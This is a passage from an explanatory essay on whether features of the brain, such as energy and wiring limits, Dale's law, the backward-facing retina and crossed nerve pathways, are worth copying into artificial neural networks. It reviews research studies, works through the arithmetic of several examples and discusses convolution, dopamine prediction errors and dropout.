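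Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". To confirm it, researchers would have to know what the brain is computing and work out the algorithm, and in vision they often don't even know the task. Most of the argument is based on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The thesis also has exceptions, because neurons sometimes compute with the timing of their spikes. It covers only what a trained brain does, not how brains learn. Whittington and Dorrell accept that exact backpropagation is implausible in brains, because brains need local learning rules.

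Engineers also can't use the distinction to decide what to copy. A small memory limits what a computer can do, but engineers wouldn't shrink it to improve the computer. And a detail with no effect on the brain's algorithm might still make an artificial network easier to train.

### Energy and firing rates

Whittington and Dorrell's favourite example of a constraint combines two limits: neurons must save energy, and their firing rates can't be negative. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables, e₁ and e₂, such as the size and brightness of an object. Each variable is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The simplest code gives each variable its own neuron and adds 1 so that the rate never falls below zero:

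z₁ = e₁ + 1, z₂ = e₂ + 1

If energy is the average squared firing rate, each neuron's energy is the variance of its firing rate plus the square of its average rate. The variance is 1/3 and the average rate is 1, so each neuron uses 4/3 and the pair uses 8/3.

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to a mixture:

z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2, z₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

This code carries the same information, because subtracting the offsets and rotating back recovers the two variables. The variance of each neuron is still 1/3. But when both variables are at −1, the first mixture falls to −√2, so the first neuron needs an offset of √2 to keep its activity from going negative. The second neuron needs the same offset for the case where e₁ is −1 and e₂ is 1. Each neuron's mean squared activity is now 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the total for the pair is 14/3, which is 75% more than in the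 unmixed code.

Neurons with one meaning each have an advantage here only because firing rates can't be negative and energy is limited. If rates could be negative, neither code would need an offset, and both would use the same energy, 2/3. The larger offset would not matter if energy were unlimited.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that this holds for any number of independent variables in a simple linear network. They also proved a more general theorem for networks that receive the variables already mixed together, and later corrected it by adding assumptions missing from the published version. They propose that the same limits explain why grid cells are separate from object-vector cells, which track where an animal is relative to an object.

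But many neurons in the brain do respond to mixtures of variables. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out when the same two limits should produce such neurons. The answer depends mostly on whether the variables reach their extremes together. Suppose one neuron responds to e₁ + e₂, or two neurons handle one variable each, and each offset adds its square to the energy used. If both variables can be −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, while the separate neurons need offsets of 1, which add 2 in total. If the variables are still uncorrelated but never very low at the same time, so that their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's offset adds only 1.44, and mixing uses less energy.

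In one test, removing a single data point changed the best code from one with separate units for each variable to one with units that mixed them. In another, a network received images with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When every combination could occur, each hidden unit specialised in either region or position. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made the units mix the two, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the limits on energy and firing rates, the units did not specialise even when region and position were independent. Neurons with one meaning each therefore depend on both the limits of tissue and the statistics of the world, and an engineer who copied only one of these would not get them.

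Limiting a network's energy can also lead it to learn a useful computation. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (Kim, Larsen and Parkes, 2023) describes an experiment in which Ali and colleagues showed sequences of handwritten digits to a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) and trained it only to keep the total input to its units low. The network learned to predict the next digit and inhibit the units about to receive it, because cancelling an expected signal reduces activity. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar, which they call predictive coding. Prediction is useful to machines too, but an engineer can train a network to predict directly, without limiting its energy.

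### Wiring length and maps

Nearby neurons in the visual cortex usually respond to similar things. In some places, neurons that prefer edges at different angles surround a central point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Whittington and Dorrell attribute such maps to the advantage of keeping axons short, and they cite studies in which limiting wiring length produced realistic visual maps, including pinwheels, in artificial networks.

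The layout of a brain map is among the clearest examples of a feature that exists because brains are made of tissue. Suppose a neuron has a strong connection, with weight 1, to a partner 1 millimetre away, and a weak one, with weight 0.1, to a partner 3 millimetres away. If the tissue a connection needs is proportional to its weight times its length, the total is 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. If the partners swapped places but kept their connections, the total would rise to 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1 units, but the neurons would compute the same thing. Natural selection can therefore favour placing strongly connected neurons close together. In software, a unit's position is only an index in a list, and a programmer can shuffle the list without changing any output if the connections are kept.

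Limits on wiring may also affect which neurons connect. Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, studied a map of 17,865 connections among 998 regions of the human cortex, based on scans of five people. They made randomly rewired versions in which every region kept its number of connections. Some versions also kept or reduced the total length of the wiring. If a property survives only in the versions with limited wiring, the cost of wiring may be enough to explain it. This was mostly the case for the cortex's hierarchical organisation. But the real cortex was significantly more modular, meaning divided into densely connected groups of regions, than any of the rewired versions. Wiring costs therefore can't fully explain its modularity, and the groups may be useful for computation.

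Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, tested what happens when a network has to learn under such a limit. They gave each unit a location in a virtual space and made long connections harder to build. In symbols, the network had to minimise

L = L_task + γ Σ |W| × D × C

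where L_task is its error on the task, W is the weight of a connection, D is the distance between the two units, C measures how easily signals can travel between them by all possible routes, and γ sets how much the limit counts. The network did a simplified maze task. It saw a goal, had to remember it after it disappeared, and then chose whichever of two options was closer to it.

The trained networks resembled brains in that they became modular and developed highly connected hubs. The University of Cambridge reported that individual units also responded to a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze, at different moments in a trial. By contrast, when variables are independent, limits on energy and firing rates favour a code in which each neuron represents one variable. These results do not contradict each other, because the limits and tasks were different, but brain-like limits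 do not always lead to neurons with one meaning each.

In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) followed this up with a stricter comparison. They placed 100 units in a 5 by 5 by 4 box and compared the spatial limit with an ordinary penalty on the total size of the weights, Σ|W|, which ignores distance. They trained 1,000 ordinary networks with each limit on the maze task, and 100 spiking networks with each on recognising spoken digits in English and German. In both cases the spatial limit produced more modular networks. It also concentrated the weights on fewer connections, most of them short, which made the wiring easier to interpret.

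However, this doesn't show that a spatial limit makes a network better at its task. Sheeran and colleagues compared the organisation of networks that could exceed 90% accuracy in the maze and 45% on the digits (where guessing gives 5%). *Paying the price for reach* (2025) examined whether the limit reduces performance, and found that a moderate penalty on wiring, with a strength between 0.05 and 0.10, gave brain-like structure without doing so. Stronger penalties affected networks of 100 or more units differently from networks of 50.

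So the limit saves wire without losing accuracy. A program running on a conventional computer gains little from that, since the distances are only simulated. Achterberg suggested that the brains of robots might come to look like ours because they too have to process a constant stream of information with limited energy. A machine with long physical wires that use energy shares one of the limits of tissue, so a layout that saves wire would help it for the same reason it helps a brain.

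### Dale's law

Dale's law, which requires all of a unit's outgoing connections to have the same sign, is harder to defend than a rule about wiring because it restricts the network without any obvious saving. Three units that all connect to one another and to themselves have nine connections. If each connection can be positive or negative, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs. Dale's law allows only 2³ = 8, because each unit has a single sign for all its outgoing connections.

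*Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) notes that imposing Dale's law on artificial networks typically reduces their performance slightly. On that evidence, the law would be a by-product of brain tissue or a historical accident.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that earlier researchers had imposed the rule badly. Most of them decided at the outset which units would be excitatory and never let them change. They also chose starting weights that could make activity grow too much as it went around the network, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues wrote the weights as

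W = ReLU(W₀) D

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first factor holds only the strengths of the connections. D holds one sign for each unit, and the network learns the signs along with the strengths. The starting weights also come from a distribution that keeps early activity under better control.

They compared this network with a plain recurrent network and with two earlier designs that obey Dale's law, each trained with two optimisation methods to keep the comparison fair. On 20 short tasks involving memory and decisions, this network matched the plain network and outperformed the earlier designs. It tolerated larger learning steps than the plain network but did worse with small ones.

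The gains were larger when conditions changed during training. In one experiment, the networks learned four tasks in sequence and repeated the sequence ten times. The tasks were to pick the stronger or the weaker of two signals, either at once or after a delay. The plain network quickly forgot earlier tasks, while the Dale's-law network kept more of them. Its gradients for opposite tasks were nearly at right angles, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that learning one interfered less with the other. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, the Dale's-law network also earned more than the plain network at landing a simulated spacecraft and making a simulated two-legged animal run.

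On vision tasks and simple algorithmic problems, though, the advantage over the plain network was much weaker. Wang and colleagues think the rule steadies learning when the training signal is noisy or keeps changing, but mostly limits what the network can represent when learning is already steady. They don't know whether networks the size of a large language model would also benefit.

The version of Dale's law that worked is also less biological than the ones that failed. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) defines the law as giving each neuron a fixed identity, but Wang's units can switch between excitation and inhibition during training. When Wang and colleagues fixed the signs at the start, performance fell. It seems worth copying the rule that all of a unit's outputs have the same sign, while letting that sign change during training.

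### Limits that also improve learning

Dale's law shows why this category is difficult to apply. A limit that exists because brains are made of tissue may still improve a machine that doesn't have to obey it. Machine-learning engineers often restrict networks on purpose, which they call regularisation. For example, they penalise large weights so that a network is less likely to memorise its training examples. If a limit copied from the brain works as a regulariser, it is a good solution for that task, even if brains have it because of chemistry.

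However, almost any limit might regularise a network to some extent, so showing that the brain's version matters requires comparing it with another limit as well as with no limit. Wang and colleagues made this comparison using a network that separated strengths from signs in the same way but learned a sign for every connection instead of one for every unit. This network could represent everything the Dale's-law network could and more, yet it did worse on all the tasks, so the reason must lie in how it learned. A plain network with the same starting weights also did worse. These results are good evidence that grouping signs by unit is useful in itself for small recurrent networks that learn from rewards or a changing series of tasks.

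The evidence for copying the physical arrangement of the cortex is weaker. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used measurements of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. They built eleven versions of a recurrent network that differed in which of three features they included: the neurons' real positions, a penalty based on how well the neurons could communicate, and starting weights based on how their activity was correlated. They trained each version 20 times on three decision tasks. One of the versions with all three features reached average accuracies of 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%, while several versions with fewer stayed near chance on the second and third tasks.

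The starting weights made the most difference. Real neuron positions also worked better than an artificial grid, and *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that a network learned better with the brain's geometry. But when Shakiba and colleagues shuffled which neuron had which starting weights, performance hardly changed, so the match between a neuron's position and its connections can't explain the gain. The values of the weights still mattered, because performance fell when they were replaced with random draws from the same overall distribution.

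The low scores of the simpler networks are also suspicious. The third task only required a network to respond to one signal and not to another, and Wang's plain recurrent network learned 20 tasks of comparable difficulty. Shakiba's simpler networks probably failed because they started from poor weights. If so, the experiment shows that data from a mouse can supply good starting weights, but a better method of choosing them might work as well without mouse data.

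Engineers have already copied the brain's limits on energy and firing rates, largely without meaning to. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU units can't have negative outputs and that the standard penalty on large weights resembles a limit on the energy synapses use. Whittington and colleagues tested whether such limits make each artificial unit represent a single variable. They trained networks on data that mixed six independent variables. With limits on negative activity, total activity and weights, the networks separated the variables into distinct groups of units. When any one of these limits was removed, the variables became mixed again. A restriction that made activity sparse did not separate them, so this effect also depends on the particular limits.

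Whether that makes the limits a good solution depends on what the engineer wants. Units with one meaning each make a network easier for people to interpret, and therefore to check. On a standard set of images that vary in six ways, the networks of Whittington and colleagues separated the six factors about as well as methods designed for the purpose, and often better, while reproducing the images accurately. The limits therefore help an engineer who wants an understandable network, whatever the network is made of. The case is weaker if the network only has to perform well on new data, and Whittington and colleagues acknowledge research that disputes whether separated codes generalise better. The limits also won't make every network readable, since by Dorrell's rule they can favour mixed units when some combinations of extreme values never occur in the data.

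## When a feature is an accident of evolutionary history

A tissue artefact helps the animal, even if a machine doesn't need it. Other features of the brain may never have helped with anything. They could still be useful in a machine, but their presence in brains gives an engineer no reason to expect that.

### Four kinds of accident

People use the word "accident" for by-products, inherited layouts, the results of genetic drift, and old traits put to new use. These arise in different ways, and recognising each requires different evidence.

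A by-product, or spandrel, is a trait that follows automatically from another trait. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) gives the navel as an example. The navel does nothing itself, and people have one only because they once needed an umbilical cord.

An inherited layout persists because changing it would break too much else. Nearly all mammals, including giraffes and whales, have seven neck bones, whereas long-necked birds have more than short-necked ones. Fitch (2012) explains in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* that the process which sets this number in the embryo also lays out the rest of the spine, so a mutation that alters it usually does other damage. Human embryos fairly commonly have a different number, but doctors find these cases in miscarriages and in infants who have died. The number of bones in a giraffe's neck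 is therefore not an adaptation, although the neck's length is.

Genetic drift is change by chance: each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, so a variant can spread without helping its carriers. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the proportions of people with different eye colours changed this way.

An *exaptation* is an old trait put to new use. The human larynx may be an example. It sits unusually low in the throat, which helps us produce distinct vowels, but it may have descended because a low larynx makes an animal's calls sound as if they come from a larger body, and only later become useful for speech. Researchers long assumed that it had evolved for speech, but in 2001 Fitch and David Reby found that some deer also have a permanently low larynx, and later work found the same in big cats. Selection can then refine a trait for its new use, so a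 feature that began as an accident does not always remain one.

### The argument over adaptationism

The word "spandrel" comes from architecture, where it means the tapering triangular space between two round arches that meet at a right angle. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, describe the spandrels beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on round arches creates these spaces, whether or not anyone plans to decorate them. At St Mark's, artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics.

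Gould and Lewontin accused other biologists of making the visitor's mistake. They objected to what they called the adaptationist programme, in which a biologist divides an animal into traits and explains each as the best design for some purpose. If a trait looks badly designed, the biologist calls it a trade-off that benefits the whole animal. If one explanation fails, the biologist tries another of the same kind.

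One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, but were much less aggressive on later visits. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the model was a fake. Barash could have checked this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model. Those researchers then proposed a different adaptive explanation that covered both results.

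Gould and Lewontin agreed that natural selection is the most important cause of evolution. They objected that biologists accepted adaptive explanations just because they were plausible, when someone can always think of a plausible one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that biologists should start by assuming that evolution produces optimal designs, because departures from the optimum reveal the constraints. Fitch recounts Dennett's analogy of a strong chess player who secretly gives up certain moves to help a beginner. The beginner can discover the handicap only by comparing the moves played with the best ones available.

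Fitch answers that everyone knows the aim in chess is to win, while the purpose of a trait is what biologists are arguing about. Fitch adds that biologists can often find the constraints directly by studying embryos, as they did with neck bones. Fitch therefore sides with the older view that biologists should call something an adaptation only after testing the alternatives.

Adaptationists also argue from complexity. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, for instance, argued that chance would be unlikely to assemble the many details of language that work well together. This is a good argument that an eye or a language faculty as a whole is an adaptation, but it gives little evidence about any single detail, and engineers usually have to decide which details to copy.

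### Why neuroscientists assume that brains are optimal

Neuroscientists have good reason to start by assuming that a feature is optimal, because the assumption often works. *Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022) traces the habit to Horace Barlow's efficient coding hypothesis of 1961, which held that the relays in sensory pathways represent an animal's surroundings with as little neural activity as possible. Later work found that codes designed to be efficient for natural sounds closely resemble those in the auditory system. The assumption also works outside the nervous system. Across 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives, the size of the eye's lenses follows the best compromise between fine detail and blur.

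Barlow later decided that he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy in the brain is useful too. He credited natural selection with the redundancy, as he had with the efficiency. Kim objects that an assumption that can explain both a feature and its opposite cannot fail a test, though he admits that historical explanations have the same weakness.

Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, argue that selection can act only on variants that embryos can produce. Genes work like a recipe in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so a change to an early step usually ruins the result. Successful changes tend to add a step at the end, duplicate a system, whose copies can then specialise, or drop a whole sequence of steps.

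Like Elber-Dorozko, they warn that researchers may pick the wrong task. A foraging animal usually meets one option at a time and must take it or move on, whereas economic theories of choice start with a person comparing two options side by side. Alex Kacelnik and colleagues showed that a model built on these take-it-or-move-on decisions also explains some odd choices that animals make when offered two options at once.

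Kim adds an argument about drift. Suppose gene variant A gives an advantage s over variant a. Over the long run, the odds of a population having A rather than a are

m e^(2Nₑs)

Here m is how many times more often mutation turns a into A than the reverse. Nₑ is the *effective population size*, which measures how exposed a population is to chance and is usually much smaller than the number of animals that breed. If m is 1 and s is 0.00001, an invertebrate with an Nₑ of a million has odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, in favour of the better variant. A vertebrate with an Nₑ of 10,000 has odds of e^0.2, or about 1.2 to one, so selection has little effect on which variant it ends up with.

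Kim doesn't conclude that vertebrate brains are full of random inefficiency. Selection acts on what an animal does, so details far below the level of behaviour can drift as long as behaviour stays the same. For example, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit that produces the lobster's stomach rhythm, each with different physical settings. About a fifth, or roughly four million, produced a rhythm like the real one, even though their settings were very different. This shows that the settings could have drifted, but not that they did.

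### Rubinov's test for by-products

Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, devised a way to look for by-products in the wiring of whole brains. The method uses maps of the connections between 112 brain areas in the mouse and 49 in the fruit fly.

Neuroscientists had reported four notable properties in these maps. Two were modules (densely connected groups) and hubs (highly connected areas), which Achterberg's networks also developed. The others were *module hierarchies*, in which small modules sit inside larger ones, and *rich clubs*, which are groups of hubs densely connected to one another. Researchers had proposed a function for each property. They suggested, for example, that rich clubs combine information from across the brain.

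Rubinov assumed that modules and hubs were basic and asked whether they were enough to produce the other two. The procedure began by measuring the total strength of the connections inside each small module and the total strength of each area's connections. A computer then shuffled the map and made a billion attempts to swap random pairs of connections. It accepted every swap that brought those totals closer to the real brain's. It accepted a swap that made the match worse with probability

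exp(−ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the increase in error and T is a "temperature" that falls slowly. Early on, the computer accepts many bad swaps, which keeps it from getting stuck. By the end it accepts almost none. The resulting network has nearly the same modules and hubs as the real brain and is otherwise as random as possible. Rubinov made 100 networks for each set of properties held fixed.

The table gives the median match, from 0 to 1, between the large modules in these networks and those in the real brain. The last row is a benchmark that fixes the large modules directly.

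| Held fixed | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring cost and hubs | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Small modules | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Small modules and hubs | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Small and large modules, and hubs | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Small modules and hubs were enough to produce most of the hierarchy. They also produced the rich clubs, with densities between 95% and 104% of those in the real brains. The likely reason is that most of an ordinary area's connections are within its own module. That leaves few for the hubs, so the hubs' many strong connections must go mostly to other hubs.

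Networks constrained only by a realistic wiring cost reproduced even the small modules poorly, scoring 0.43 for the mouse and 0.48 for the fly. Samu, Seth and Nowotny likewise found that wiring cost cannot fully explain why the human cortex is modular.

The results for the fly are less secure. With a second method of generating random networks, fixing the small modules alone gave a better match to the fly's large modules than fixing both modules and hubs. Rubinov also showed that rich clubs follow from modules and hubs, but did not test whether modules and hubs would follow from rich clubs and hierarchies. Rubinov assumes that selection favoured modules and hubs for their own effects, and says that later work should test this.

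The result is useful to engineers even if that assumption is wrong. Someone who builds a network with brain-like modules and hubs will probably get rich clubs without adding them. Showing that rich clubs are beneficial would require a comparison network with the same modules and hubs. By-products can also become useful. One of the mouse's rich clubs corresponds to the default-mode network, which in humans is active in self-reflection and personal memory. Rubinov suggests that this rich club began as a by-product and was later used in human thought.

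### The backward-facing retina

The vertebrate retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, faces backwards, so light has to cross several layers of neurons before it reaches the rods and cones that detect it. The axons that carry signals to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole. Each eye has a blind spot there because the hole has no rods or cones.

The blind spot is clearly a by-product. Axons that lie in front of the retina have to pass through it somewhere, so we can explain the gap without assuming that it ever helped an animal see.

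Cisek and Hayden explain the backward retina as an inherited layout. In early ancestors of vertebrates, light-sensitive cells pointed outwards from a flat sheet of nervous tissue. When that sheet rolled into a tube, the cells ended up pointing into it. This did little harm to a small, transparent animal that used light mainly to tell day from night. Eyes later grew out from the tube with the cells still facing away from the light, and turning them round would have disrupted the later steps of development. Octopuses and their relatives don't form such a tube, and their light-sensitive cells face the light. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) also explores whether the inversion was an unavoidable result of how the eye formed.

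The developmental explanation is better supported than Kim's speculation that genetic drift also contributed. He points to the small effective populations of vertebrates, but he places the feature's origin in ancient animals with large ones, where drift should have been weak by his own formula.

Other researchers have found benefits in the arrangement. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, showed that long support cells carry light through the tissue. In Scientific American, a researcher describes shining 27 colours of light through guinea pig retinas. The light gathered into columns through the layers, and simulations indicated that excess blue light scatters to the rods around the cones. The backward layout may also save space, which matters most in small eyes. Robinson and colleagues mention another possible benefit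 from some neurons at the front of the retina, which detect light themselves and use it to control the pupil and the body clock. They described this in 2015 as the consensus explanation for the layout, but Cisek and Hayden still held in 2022 that the layout had no adaptive explanation.

These benefits don't all count equally. Cells that guide light through the tissue mostly solve a problem that a forward-facing retina would not have. The same may be true of the mirror-like layer that makes a cat's eyes shine at night. *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (Human Evolution Blog, 2023) reports that such layers evolved dozens of times in vertebrates and considers whether they compensate for the backward retina. But catching more light at night would help any eye, so the number of times they evolved cannot settle the question. Sorting colours and saving space could be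 real advantages if a forward-facing retina could not do them as well.

Even if the retina's backward orientation has advantages, that doesn't show it evolved because of them. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the layout has many benefits that evolution might never have exploited if eyes had started out the other way round. On this account both sides are partly right, because the orientation came from ancestry and later evolution made good use of it.

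The circuits of the retina may have a similar history. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* proposes that a burrowing ancestor lost the eyes on the sides of its head but kept one in the middle, which already contained two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Parts of this middle eye later became our two retinas, with a new type of neuron linking the two kinds of cell. SciTechDaily's *Humans owe their eyes to a tiny one eyed cyclops* describes the pineal gland, which helps regulate sleep, as another remnant of that eye. If the hypothesis is right, the order of cell types in the retina partly reflects which cells were available, but the computations the retina performs could still be good solutions.

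For a machine, the orientation itself is easy to judge. Most digital cameras once had sensors with metal wiring in front of the light detectors, because that design was easier to manufacture. When manufacturers put the wiring behind the detectors, the sensors caught more light.

### What would justify the verdict

Critics called the retina badly designed long before anyone measured how its support cells carry light. Failing to find a function is evidence of an accident only to the extent that the search would have found a function if there were one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a feature is an accident, and d the probability that the search would detect a real function. If the search finds nothing, then

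P(accident) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being an accident before researchers look for its function. If they find none, and their search had a 40% chance of detecting a function that exists, the probability of an accident rises only to about 63%. With a 90% chance of detection, it rises to about 91%. Searches in the brain are often weak, because researchers don't know which task a feature might serve and test animals on only a few.

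Direct evidence of how a feature arose is better support for calling it an accident. To call it a by-product, a researcher should name the trait it follows from and show that this trait is enough to produce it. If the feature is an inherited layout, related species should share it even though they live differently, and studies of embryos should show why changing it does harm. Drift is plausible if the feature varies without affecting behaviour and the population is small enough for chance to outweigh selection. If the feature is an old trait put to a new use, the evidence must show that the trait came first, as human hands had five fingers long before anyone made tools.

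Robinson and colleagues propose criteria for by-products that combine the two kinds of evidence. The harm done by a long-lasting by-product must not outweigh the benefit of the traits it comes with. It should lack an obvious benefit or a plausible route by which selection could have produced it. There should also be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of. They apply these criteria to consciousness, which they suggest might follow from the brain's complexity. But nobody knows why complexity would produce consciousness, so their argument shows only that consciousness could be an accident, which is all they set out to show.

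### Crossed pathways

Each half of the brain mostly controls the opposite side of the body and receives touch signals from it, because the nerve pathways cross the midline. But each half of the cerebellum deals mainly with its own side of the body, and smell signals mostly stay on the side they came from, so a brain can work with uncrossed pathways.

In the 1890s the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that the crossing of nerve pathways began with vision. The lens of an eye reverses the image from left to right. In an animal with an eye on each side of its head, uncrossed nerves would put the two halves of the scene next to each other in the wrong order. Crossed nerves restore the order, and Cajal thought that the pathways for movement then crossed to match. But the brain does not need this order, because neurons could combine the two halves wherever they lay, though perhaps with longer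 axons. In that case the crossing would be an artefact of biological tissue, since it would serve only to keep axons short.

Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 2013 that the crossing of nerve pathways between the brain and body is a by-product. The main nerve cord runs along the belly in insects and worms but along the back in vertebrates, which suggests that the body plan of a vertebrate ancestor turned upside down. If the body made a half-turn while the head stayed as it was, the pathways between them would have crossed. Kinsbourne identifies a change that would produce the crossing, as a by-product explanation should, but the position of the nerve cord doesn't show that the head stayed still.

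In 2008 Troy Shinbrot and Wise Young offered a mathematical reason for selection to favour crossed wiring between brain and body. They calculated that when a three-dimensional brain is connected to a three-dimensional body and neighbouring points are kept together, crossed wiring tolerates errors better as the number of connections grows. If they are right, crossing might also help a machine with a great many physical wires.

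The crossing is therefore an unresolved case. In software, however, it makes no difference, just as the layout of a brain map makes none.

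## Why a feature that helps the brain may not help a machine

Software gains nothing from crossed nerve pathways, whatever the reason they evolved. Most features of the brain are harder to judge, and engineers have to test them. A feature is *useful to copy* if it improves a well-tuned artificial system while data, computing power and hardware stay the same:

best P(with F) > best P(without F)

"Best" here means the highest score an engineer can reach by tuning settings such as the size of the learning step, with equal tuning effort on both sides. Performance can mean accuracy or how little energy the machine needs to reach a given accuracy.

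By this measure, a feature that solves a problem well may not be useful to copy, because some networks develop it on their own. A feature that arose from a limit of biological tissue can still be useful on a chip that has the same limit.

### Why weak baselines mislead

Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Distinctive properties of biological neural networks and recent advances in bottom-up approaches*, observe that replacing part of an artificial network with its biological counterpart generally doesn't improve on the original. Many individual papers still report improvements, but weak *baselines* (the comparison networks without the biological feature) can explain some of them.

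A useless feature can seem to improve a network if researchers tune that network more than the one they compare it with. Suppose the feature has no effect on accuracy, which varies between training runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher who tries ten versions of the network with the feature and reports the best, but trains the ordinary network only once, will on average find a gain of about 1.5 points.

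The network used as a baseline may also be out of date. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) describes a network with brain-inspired filters that recognised partly covered digits, letters and clothes better than LeNet5 did. But LeNet5 dates from the 1990s, and a modern network might recognise the covered images without special filters.

Networks being compared may also differ in size. The experiments in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) include a recurrent network with 161 million parameters and a non-recurrent counterpart with 134.5 million. The paper warns that this difference of about 20% would confound a direct comparison. A reader might otherwise credit recurrence with a gain that came from the extra parameters.

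### Local filters from the visual cortex

Convolution is the clearest case of a successful copy. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons early in the visual cortex respond to small patches of the scene, and that later ones combine their signals. Fellous and colleagues trace how Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun turned this hierarchy into convolutional networks. Such a network slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights everywhere:

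y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b))

Here x(i, j) is the brightness of a pixel, and the sum runs over the positions (a, b) that the filter covers. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, connecting every pixel to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 784², or 614,656, weights. A 3-by-3-pixel filter needs nine. Engineers copied the local filters and the hierarchy from the brain, but they added weight sharing themselves, since neurons in different parts of the cortex have separate synapses.

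In recent years, vision transformers have partly replaced convolution. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch use information from any other, near or far. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), the widely used DINOv2 relies on vision transformers, while CLIP, which matches images with text, has both transformer and convolutional versions.

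A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring patches of an image usually belong together, whereas a vision transformer has to learn this from data. The assumption should therefore help most when training images are scarce, but it may still help with the 1.2 million in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reports that a transformer with added spatial assumptions classified 83.0% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Six other models of similar size scored between 80.9% and 82.7%, though they also differed from it in other ways.

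### Reward prediction errors and dopamine

The reward prediction error is central to temporal-difference learning. Suppose an animal sees a light and then gets juice worth 1 unit of reward. At first it expects nothing, so the juice causes an error of 1. After enough repetitions, the light predicts the juice. The error is now 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. The dopamine neurons Schultz recorded followed the same pattern, firing at the light instead of the juice and pausing when an expected reward was missing.

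The prediction error in reinforcement learning does not seem to have come from neuroscience, although The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists reinforcement learning among the ideas that AI took from the field. Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, and neuroscientists matched its prediction error to dopamine in the 1990s. Sutton and Barto had drawn on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, so they took a description of behaviour from biology and worked out the algorithm themselves.

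The method is useful in machines regardless of its history. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, train on prediction errors of this kind.

### Unreliable synapses and dropout

Synapses often fail: a spike arrives and no transmitter comes out. Dropout makes artificial units unreliable on purpose. For each training example, the computer switches off every unit with probability p and divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p. The average output stays the same:

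p × 0 + (1 − p) × x/(1 − p) = x

If p is 0.5, a unit whose normal output is 3 sends 0 half the time and 6 the other half. Because any unit may be missing, the network can't depend on a few fragile combinations of units, and it memorises less of its training data. After training, all the units stay on.

When Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes and so favours genes that work well with many others. The Transmitter traces dropout to synaptic failure, but the two are only loosely alike. Dropout silences whole units and only during training, whereas synapses fail one at a time throughout life. Synaptic failure is therefore better seen as an analogy for dropout than as its source. Dropout is also less useful for some of today's machines. Developers of large language models often leave it out because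 most of the training text is used only once or a few times, which gives the model less chance to memorise it.

### Recurrent connections and transformers

The cortex is full of loops, and recurrent networks copy them. At each step, a recurrent network combines new input with its own previous state, which lets it remember earlier inputs. According to The Transmitter, such networks seemed the way forward for speech and language a decade ago.

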